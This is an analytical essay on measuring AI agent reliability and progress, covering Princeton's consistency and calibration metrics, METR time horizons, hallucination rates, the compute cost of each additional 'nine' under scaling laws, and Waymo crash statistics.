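| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 87% | 100% |
| Share of runs without a rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Calibration compares an agent's confidence with its success rate. The average gap between the two shrank from 27 percentage points to 11. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across all 15 models, calibration clearly improved, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA it stagnated, and in some recent models it got worse.

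To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction the way a hurried user might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench. On GAIA, agents kept between 66 and 100 percent of their accuracy, according to *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of Princeton's dashboard.

Nearly all the agents coped well when the researchers introduced faults into 20 percent of calls to tools or other software. The test was easier than that figure suggests, because their published code retries each faulty call up to three times. Under the probabilities set in the code, only about 2 percent of all calls would end in a failure that the agent had to deal with.

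Rule violations have become much rarer since 2024. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives that early model a compliance score of 0.359 on τ-bench, so it broke a rule about 64 percent of the time. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Does reliability really lag?

The researchers wanted their measures to be independent of accuracy. This lets them compare a weak agent with a strong one, but it also lets an agent score well by failing every time. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same outcome consistency, 0.84, although Haiku's accuracy is 12.9 percent and Flash's is 79.2 percent.

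A consistency score of 0.84 means that two runs of the same task disagree a little over 10 percent of the time. In half of those cases, the first run succeeds and the second fails, which makes about 5 or 6 cases per 100 pairs of runs. A second run therefore fails after about 7 percent of Flash's successes and at least 39 percent of Haiku's, a difference that the consistency score does not show.

This may also partly explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more ways to solve a task, and so varying more between runs. But some small models may be consistent mainly because they consistently fail. The researchers suggest this when they discuss why some agents are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

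The overall reliability score is also hard to compare with accuracy because it has much less room to rise. Haiku's robustness already averaged 0.92 across the two benchmarks, so even a perfect agent could score only 0.08 higher on robustness. One way to allow for this is to measure what share of the remaining gap to a perfect score each new model closes, as error rates do for accuracy. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 made 48 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.2 and its reliability score was 42 percent closer to 1, so by this measure reliability improved nearly as fast as accuracy.

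On the GAIA benchmark, reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. *Provider*, the page on Google's models in Princeton's dashboard, shows accuracy rising from 52.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which halves the error rate. The reliability score rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, which removes less than a fifth of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Since both comparisons measure how much of the gap to a perfect score was closed, the lag is not just an effect of comparing two different scales.

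However, reliability does not lag behind accuracy in either pair of models if it is measured by how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task. The accuracy and consistency of the two Gemini models on GAIA imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro would solve a task twice in a row a little over 40 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 70 percent. That gain is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy.

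On τ-bench, the published scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 fit three runs per task, not the five that the paper describes. If there were three, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. The share of tasks solved every time therefore rose by at least 19 percentage points, as much as accuracy did. But the test is small. Also assuming three runs, GPT-5.2 solved six tasks in some runs but not others, and GPT-5.5 did so on five, so a single task explains the difference in their outcome consistency. Their compliance scores differ by one run.

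The researchers answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. In their data, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 62.8 percent of GAIA tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another agent solved 68.5 percent with a consistency of 0.84. Two runs of the same task disagreed about two and a half times as often for GPT-5.5. Reliability also varies by benchmark, and Princeton's *Agent* dashboard gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA.

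The researchers answer the objection that consistency is not always desirable. Somebody who asks for ideas may want different ones each time, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may cope better with obstacles. They suggest that users drop or reweight the measures that do not suit their purpose. They also acknowledge that they used only one set of agent software for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge rule violations.

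### Why METR's two horizons grow together

If reliability lagged behind ability, the 80 percent time horizon might be expected to grow more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. METR's early estimates had both doubling about every seven months, and in May 2026 it still described the two trends as "very similar". In January 2026, METR estimated faster growth for the 50 percent horizon, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change from earlier estimates came from a new selection of tasks.

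These results don't contradict Princeton's, because a time horizon depends on how often an agent succeeds, not on whether repeated runs of a task agree. When an agent becomes able to do more tasks, its METR time horizon grows, but its Princeton consistency score can stay flat or fall.

Imagine an agent whose 80 percent horizon is always a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, and a benchmark made up of one-hour tasks that are all equally hard. With METR's type of curve, the agent's odds of success on each task equal its 50 percent horizon in hours:

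| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Accuracy on one-hour tasks | Outcome consistency | Chance of two successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 20% | 0.36 | 4% |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 80% | 0.36 | 64% |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 94% | 0.78 | 89% |

Both horizons quadruple from each row to the next. Outcome consistency drops to zero in the second row and returns to its original value in the third, because an agent that fails four times in five is as consistent as one that succeeds four times in five. Comparing only the first and third rows would show no improvement in consistency, even though the chance of two successes in a row rose from 4 to 64 percent. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their consistency scores move less than this. But as an agent goes from always failing a task to always solving it, it still passes through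 a stage where it solves the task only sometimes.

METR's trends are also consistent with a version of the Princeton argument. If the 80 percent horizon remains about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, agents are not becoming more dependable on tasks near the limit of their ability. Users will see fewer failures if they give each new model the same tasks as before, but just as many if they give it the longest tasks it can complete half the time.

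The two groups also tested different things. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work that a program can score, and its time horizons do not measure whether an agent still succeeds when a task is reworded or whether it can predict when it is likely to fail.

### When an agent may decline

When an agent may decline a task, its error rate depends on two numbers:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × h

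Here h is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calls this the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026 and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November.

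The calculation leaves out every question Astra got right, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of its answers were wrong. The table shows the error rates that these two values of h would produce at various accuracies. The accuracies are examples, not the models' own results.

| Accuracy | Error rate if h is 59% | Error rate if h is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.5% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 17.7% | 1.2% |
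| 90% | 5.9% | 0.4% |

A model that answers only half the questions correctly but rarely guesses can make a third as many errors as a model with 90 percent accuracy that guesses often. The model that rarely guesses then ranks higher by nines, despite its lower accuracy.

The hallucination rate can also rise while errors become rarer. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, so h is 10/50, or 20 percent. Its successor answers 85 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 9. It makes fewer errors, but h doubles to 6/15, or 40 percent, because the successor correctly answers most of the questions that the older model declined.

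Declining to answer helps most when a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 was a leader on important benchmarks but had difficulty distinguishing what it knew from what it did not. In Princeton's tests on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

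An agent that would solve 80 of 100 tasks could halve its error rate by declining half of them at random. It would then solve about 40 and fail about 10, so its accuracy would also halve, and it would still fail one in five of the tasks it attempts. If it could predict exactly which tasks it would fail, it would decline only those 20, keep its accuracy of 80 percent and make no errors.

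## How much compute or effort does each further nine take?

Developers can make a language model more accurate by training it with more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations. Experiments have shown fairly precisely how extra compute improves a model's ability to predict text. With a few assumptions, we can use these results to estimate how much compute each further nine takes, and the amount is enormous. Recent models have gained nines much faster than this estimate would allow, because developers also found other ways to cut errors.

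### From training loss to error rate

During training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Some of this loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The rest, L, follows a power law in compute, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor always divides L by a fixed factor:

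L = A × C^(−α)

C is the compute used in training, and researchers estimate A and α from experiments.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) converts loss into an error rate. If the irreducible loss is negligible, a model with a loss of L per token gives the right token with a probability of about e^(−L). If the tokens are independent, it then succeeds at a task that needs T right tokens in a row with probability e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is roughly LT. With a loss of 0.001 per token, a model would fail about 10 percent of tasks that need 100 tokens. To fail only 1 percent of them, it would need a tenth of the loss.

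Putting the two formulas together gives

nines ≈ α × log₁₀(C) − log₁₀(A × T)

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds α nines. Longer tasks start with fewer nines but gain them at the same rate.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. That makes α about 0.154, so a full nine takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 3.1 million, times the compute. At constant prices, adding a nine would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $310 trillion, more than twice the world's yearly economic output.

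The assumptions affect the starting level more than the slope. The formula counts every departure from one exact answer as an error, although many answers have several correct wordings. It also spreads the loss evenly over all tasks, so if LT averages 0.1, it predicts an error rate of nearly 10 percent. If all the loss came from one task in a hundred, the model would fail at most 1 percent of tasks.

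*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the slope. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that minus the logarithm of accuracy fell as a power law in compute, as e^(−LT) implies, with a different exponent for each benchmark. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average.

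This test hardly reached the range where people count nines. The sizes of the prediction errors imply that the largest models exceeded 90 percent accuracy on only one benchmark, a set of science questions. Krajewski and colleagues also have no explanation for the power law, and they did not test models trained further after learning to predict text.

### Ninety times the compute, or a million?

Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, gives a far higher price. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes "a million times as much compute". He was referring to scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, in which loss falls with an exponent of about 0.05. The figure of 90 comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent between the two. Small differences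 in the exponent change the price enormously:

| Experiments | Exponent | Compute to halve errors | Compute for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.154 | 90 times | 3.1 million times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700 times | 57 billion times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Much of the gap between the last two rows probably arises because Ord halved total loss, from 6 to 3, which includes the part that no model can remove. Gundlach and colleagues put that part at 1.9 for their data. If it was similar in OpenAI's data, the removable loss fell from 4.1 to 1.1, a factor of 3.7, for the same millionfold increase in compute. That means about 1,450 times the compute per halving and an exponent of 0.095, almost the same as Gundlach and colleagues found. Chinchilla's higher exponent came from different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

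An older forecast falls in the same range. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extrapolated one model's pass rate and found that a billion-dollar version would reach about 80 percent and a trillion-dollar version only 90 percent. Halving the errors would therefore take a thousand times the money, which gives an exponent of about 0.10. But by the time CSET published this, record pass rates were already higher because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

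### Why recent models improved faster

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. At that rate, even with Chinchilla's exponent, halving the error rate would take 1.8 years and gaining a nine would take six.

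Agents have improved several times faster than that. OpenAI's models nearly halved their errors on τ-bench in the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, though the test was small. METR used much more data to estimate that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Under the pⁿ model, doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate, so error rates were also halving about every four months. If the hazard rate falls during a task, a smaller cut in errors would double the horizon. But even with a Weibull shape of 0.6, compute and algorithms together would still take about 13 months to double it.

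Better algorithms could close some of this gap if they changed the exponent. Ord says that each year of progress only lowers the constant in front. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found negligible changes in the exponents of past models, which supports his view. Gundlach and colleagues disagree about one major change, the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers that nearly all language models now use. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which suggests that the transformer has a better exponent.

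That finding is weaker support for Ord's critics than it seems. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent hardly changed. Their largest model also had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at 2023 scale. Their study stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on two other methods.

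Letting a model think longer before it answers can also reduce errors. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. By the formula, that would add only 0.15 nines, which means removing 30 percent of errors. Thinking models had a far larger advantage on the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, so an average gain in compute can badly understate how much a method helps on long tasks. However, the user pays for the extra thinking every time, while the developer pays for training once.

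The other method is reinforcement learning. Its results can vary considerably with the choice of training problems, even when the amount of compute is fixed. In the maths experiment by Motwani and colleagues, a model trained on chains of problems made a third fewer errors on chains of two than one trained on single problems with the same compute.

Ord points out a limit to such gains in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), which discusses his essays. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the result, and developers concentrate on skills they care about, so progress on coding and maths benchmarks may overstate progress on other work.

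### Is scaling poor value?

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that the scaling laws are evidence of poor returns, although people often cite them as a reason for optimism. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord remarks that in any other field, people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources, and would see the need for such increases as a sign that the method was failing. With Chinchilla's exponent, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts errors by a little less than half.

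He doesn't conclude that the companies were foolish. The largest training runs still cost far less than a large company could afford, and the benefits might grow much faster than the technical measures of quality, especially if AI could replace a large share of human labour or improve itself.

In the discussion thread, Ben West described OpenAI's case for investment as a claim that costs grow exponentially but so does the value of the models. On a simple reading of METR's results, doubling the length of a task only doubles its value in wages, which could not justify 90 times the compute. West thought this reading implausibly simple and asked for evidence on how value changes with ability.

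Ord was sceptical of OpenAI's evidence, two charts showing compute and revenue both tripling every year. If compute caused the revenue, ten times the compute would have brought in ten times the revenue, but he thought it more likely that growing revenue let OpenAI buy more compute. His objection is reasonable, but it leaves West's question open, and neither of them had data on what customers would pay for another nine.

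Another reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, says that even if investment stops growing, better algorithms and hardware will still multiply effective compute by ten about every 1.6 years, and predicts "continued immense growth in capabilities" as a result. That growth looks much smaller when measured in nines, because at 0.15 nines for each tenfold increase, one nine would take about ten years.

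Even that assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that this might not happen, because the largest past gains appeared only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their budgets were growing, and with fixed budgets they might look for different ones.

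The same post's stronger point is that developers have already twice found new ways to use compute, in reinforcement learning and in longer thinking. Ord accepts that more such methods may extend the trend. He predicts that scaling will become roughly half as important to progress, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards, so the rapid gains of 2026 do not contradict him.

### The march of nines

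By contrast, Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that progress is a "march of nines" and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". In his account, a working demo has only the first nine, and the product may need four more. He said a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 had made him think the technology was nearly ready.

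His evidence is mostly his own experience. He said that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, then added that he didn't know the number. That would be about two years per nine, but he gave no error rates and did not say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. Equal work per nine is also hard to establish from memory, since a company's staff, data and computers can all grow over five years.

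The claim also differs from the scaling laws. Under Karpathy's rule, the fifth nine takes as much work as the second, whereas under the scaling laws each nine multiplies the compute required by a constant, so the fifth takes vastly more. As long as compute budgets grow exponentially, the scaling laws also imply that each nine takes the same amount of time. With compute growing fourfold a year, for example, an increase of 3.1 million times takes about 11 years, whichever nine it adds. If the budget stopped growing, progress would continue at the same speed under Karpathy's rule but slow drastically under the scaling laws.

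Which rule applies may depend on how the remaining problems are distributed. Karpathy talks of "pockets of behavior that need patching". Suppose engineers fix one problem at a time, starting with the most common, and every fix takes the same effort:

| How common the problems are | Fixes for the first nine | Fixes for the second | Fixes for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally common problems | 900 | 90 | 9 |
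| Each causes half as many failures as the one before | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| The nth causes 1/(n × (n + 1)) of all failures | 9 | 90 | 900 |

The 3.3 is an average, so it need not be a whole number. Karpathy's rule holds in the middle row. In the bottom row, where a long list of rare problems remains, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before. In the top row, the later nines take the fewest fixes.

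Fogelson and colleagues note a similar contrast for models that try a question many times and keep an answer that passes a test. If all questions were equally hard, the failure rate would fall exponentially with the number of attempts, so each nine would take the same number of extra attempts. On benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions, the failure rate falls more slowly, as a power law.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubted that other uses of AI would take as long as driving. He argued that self-driving teams spent years teaching cars to recognise what they saw, whereas language models now come with much of that common sense. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still make many mistakes. He added that a software error can leak the personal data of millions of people, so some code needs as many nines as a car does. But Patel's argument mainly concerns the early nines.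 A model that starts with good general knowledge may reach 90 or 99 percent quickly and still have many rare problems left to fix.

### What the driverless-car record shows

Crash statistics are the best public check on whether reliability is still gaining nines. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), provides an independent check over about 50 million miles.

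| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Nines gained over human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.74 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.75 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Crashes in the Insurance Institute's study | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.50 |

These are large improvements in safety, but most amount to less than one nine. If only injury crashes count as failures, human drivers have 5.4 nines per mile and Waymo has 6.1. The figure for serious crashes is uncertain because it is based on only about three crashes. Waymo also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police. It made no such adjustment for airbag crashes, where the reduction is about the same.

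Waymo's rates have continued to fall. Its safety page lists 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles at an earlier date, and the latest figures imply about 66 in 220.6 million. The 149.5 million miles in between therefore had about 32 crashes, so the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.21 per million miles, a gain of about a third of a nine. Some of the change may come from a different mix of cities. For injury crashes, Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the same 82 percent reduction in September as in March, but this figure covers all miles since the start, so recent progress changes it slowly.

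The mix of crashes that remain is also different. Waymo had 11 airbag crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 206. It had 28 rear-end airbag crashes, compared with 48 for human drivers. If other drivers caused many of those 28, Waymo could not eliminate them even by driving perfectly, and they would set a floor under its crash rate, much as label errors set a floor under the error rate on a benchmark.

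A driverless car's crash rate also depends on more than its software. Karpathy pointed out that remote staff help these cars, so companies have partly moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system. A company can gain nines by hiring more remote staff or avoiding difficult streets, as well as by improving the car.

The record therefore supports Karpathy's view that reliability keeps improving long after the first impressive demo, but not his claim that every nine takes equal work. Testing that claim would require yearly figures for failures per mile, including failures that remote staff prevented, and for the engineering hours and compute that went into each year's improvement.

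## Do late gains accelerate when progress is counted in errors?

When errors halve at a steady pace, gains shrink in accuracy, stay equal in nines and grow in horizon length, as the earlier example of a doubling horizon showed. The table follows an agent that starts with a step accuracy of 90 percent and whose developers halve its error rate every year:

| Year | Accuracy | Points gained | Nines | Nines gained | Horizon at 50% success | Steps gained |
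|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – | 1.0 | – | 6.6 steps | – |
| 1 | 95% | 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 13.5 steps | 6.9 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 27.4 steps | 13.9 |
| 3 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 55.1 steps | 27.7 |

These four test results could be used to claim either that progress is stalling or that it is accelerating. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that either claim needs a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.

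### How often do the scales disagree?

A little calculus shows that this disagreement is normal. Write the error rate at time t as

error rate = e^(−g(t))

Here g is the number of nines multiplied by about 2.3. Its slope, g′, is the speed at which the system gains nines, and g″ is positive when that speed rises and negative when it falls. Differentiating each measure twice gives the condition under which it speeds up:

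| Measure | Formula | Speeds up when |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − e^(−g) | g″ > (g′)² |
| Nines | g / 2.3 | g″ > 0 |
| Horizon length at 50% success | about 0.69 × e^g | g″ > −(g′)² |

If the error rate is e^(−g), the second derivative of accuracy is (g″ − (g′)²) × e^(−g), which is negative whenever g″ is below (g′)². So when g″ is between −(g′)² and (g′)², gains in accuracy slow down while gains in horizon length speed up, and gains in nines can do either.

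At the upper limit, the error rate falls by the same number of points every year, such as from 10 percent to 7.5, 5 and 2.5. Accuracy then rises in a straight line, which can't last because another year at that pace would bring the error rate to zero. At the lower limit, as in the earlier example, the error rate falls from 10 percent to 5, 3.3 and 2.5, and the horizon grows by about seven steps each time.

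Between these limits, a horizon can grow by more steps each year even as developers cut the error rate by a smaller factor. Suppose they divide it by 3 in the first year, by 2.5 in the second and by 2 in the third. The yearly gain in nines shrinks from 0.48 to 0.40 and then 0.30. But the horizon grows from 6.6 steps to 20, 52 and then 104, so its yearly gain rises from 14 steps to 31 and then 52.

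The range is wide. When errors halve every year, g′ is 0.69, and the speed would have to change at a rate of about 70 percent a year to leave the range. Faster progress makes the range wider still, so the shapes of the accuracy and horizon curves reveal least when a field is moving quickly. (If the hazard rate falls during a task, with a Weibull shape κ below 1, the lower limit drops to −(g′)²/κ and the range widens again.)

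Plotting the horizon on a logarithmic axis removes most of the ambiguity, because the curve then tracks the number of nines. A constant doubling time means the agent gains nines at a constant rate, and a shorter doubling time means it gains them faster.

### Nines can bend upward too

Nines have their own way of suggesting an acceleration. If x is the natural logarithm of a system's odds of success, its error rate is 1/(1 + e^x), and therefore

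nines = log₁₀(1 + e^x)

This curve is nearly flat while x is far below zero, bends upward around zero and then straightens out. The table shows a system whose odds of success rise tenfold every year.

| Odds of success | Log-odds (base 10) | Accuracy | Points gained | Nines | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | −2 | 1.0% | – | 0.00 | – |
| 1 to 10 | −1 | 9.1% | 8.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
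| 1 to 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 40.9 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 1 | 1 | 90.9% | 40.9 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| 100 to 1 | 2 | 99.0% | 8.1 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Progress in log-odds is perfectly steady, yet the yearly gain in nines grows about 27-fold before it settles at one.

When log-odds rise steadily, a system gains nines at a rate proportional to its accuracy. At 50 percent accuracy, the rate is half of what it approaches near 100 percent, and at 90 percent accuracy it is nine tenths. This effect can therefore at most double the rate once accuracy has passed 50 percent, and it adds almost nothing above 90 percent, so any larger speed-up must have another cause.

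Log-odds alone can mislead in the other direction, suggesting a slowdown when errors fall by the same proportion each year. If errors halve every year from 50 percent, the system gains 0.3 nines each year, but its base-10 log-odds rise by 0.48, then 0.37, then 0.33.

### Slowdowns on a percentage scale

The rule explains why Constantin changed her mind about ImageNet in 2017. Her line in nines was straight, so g″ was close to zero, and in that case accuracy has to slow down. The results were therefore not evidence of a limit or an acceleration.

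People still argue from flattening percentages. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 blog post, criticises the management professor Ethan Mollick for fitting exponential curves to scores on four benchmarks. The post is right that no percentage can grow exponentially for long. Mollick's curve for GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts, would have passed 100 percent in April 2026.

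The post then goes too far in the other direction. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from about 12 to 94 percent along an S-shaped curve, which the post treats as evidence that AI progress is slowing. But the usual S-shaped curve, the logistic, is a straight line in log-odds. If it fits the scores, the models' odds of a right answer grew by the same factor every month, even as the scores leveled off near the top.

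The post also notes that GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher on GDPval than GPT-5.2, a smaller gain than any before it. With GPT-5.4 at 83 percent, the share of failures fell by about two fifths, from 29 to 17 percent, and the odds of success doubled. OpenAI released the two models three months apart.

### Why laggards seem to catch up

A ceiling also affects comparisons between developers. Imagine that a leading lab halves its model's error rate every four months while a smaller lab takes eight months, and that both start at 10 percent:

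| Month | Leader's accuracy | Follower's accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in nines | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 8 | 97.5% | 95% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 27 steps | 14 steps |
| 16 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 | 111 steps | 27 steps |
| 24 | 99.8% | 98.75% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 443 steps | 55 steps |

From month 8 onwards the follower appears to be catching up in accuracy, although it falls further behind in nines and in horizon length.

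Fogelson and colleagues prove that, on a measure with an upper limit, a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially and one whose spending stays fixed always end up at the same score. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the compute available to each grows without end, though at different speeds. A score that never falls as compute grows and cannot pass a limit must settle at some value, which both developers eventually approach.

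The gap between the developers usually persists on measures without an upper limit. It closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Nines grow with the logarithm of compute, so the gap in nines keeps widening.

In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so small programs have caught up with large ones in how often they beat people. But in a game without draws, one program's lead in strength over another can in principle grow without limit.

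Fogelson and colleagues also drew both kinds of chart from a single trend in METR's time horizons. The leader's advantage in time horizon keeps growing, while the gap in success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours eventually closes, though it can widen for years first. These are stylised estimates, but the proof shows that cheap models' scores can approach the leaders' even if the leaders have not slowed down.

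### What the current trends show

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) largely avoid the distortions at the top and bottom of the scale. The research group Epoch AI calculates the ECI from the results of many benchmarks. In the kind of statistical model behind it, each benchmark or question has a difficulty, and

log-odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. One more point of ability adds the same amount to a question's log-odds whether the model usually fails it or usually passes. METR's curve works in the same way, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. A straight line on either chart therefore means steady progress in log-odds, and both lines have become steeper:

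| | Earlier trend | Recent trend | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | doubled every 7 months | doubles every 3.6 months | 1.9 times |
| ECI | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 times |

The 3.6-month figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. For the ECI, the earlier trend covers models that do not reason before they answer, and the recent one covers leading reasoning models since September 2024. The two measures agree fairly well, since one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 3.5 ECI points under the earlier trends and corresponds to about 4.2 now.

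These trends can be converted into nines of reliability on tasks of a fixed length. If the 80 percent horizon stays at a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, an agent's odds of success on a given task grow in proportion to its horizon. For an agent that already succeeds most of the time, a tenfold increase in those odds adds about one nine. That increase took 23 months at the old speed and takes 12 months at the new one. The conversion assumes that METR's curve also holds at two or three nines.

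Past results can appear to accelerate by chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, predicted results the researchers had held back. They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, which has models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

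A single straight line fit the first three poorly. The best fit was a pair of lines, with a jump in ability when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the tests cannot distinguish one sudden change from continuing acceleration. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the break in the ECI at April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, and the break in METR's horizons at October 2024.

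A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on this benchmark, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for such conditions. Also, only about a year of results predates the first reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The same benchmark looks very different in hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of WeirdML task that leading models can do doubles about every 4.8 months:

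| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours |

The horizon grew by 1.5 hours in the first year of the table and by 23 hours in the last six months. A reader could call this explosive growth, and Epoch AI could still be right that WeirdML shows no acceleration, because growth with a constant doubling time forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

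It is less clear whether progress has sped up again since 2024. Epoch AI's trend line predicted an ECI of about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174. The record, which Globaia lists as 174, was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line, but one record is weak evidence that the trend has steepened. METR's estimates do not clearly show a second speed-up either. Its doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days it estimated in January for models released since 2024, although the tasks have changed.

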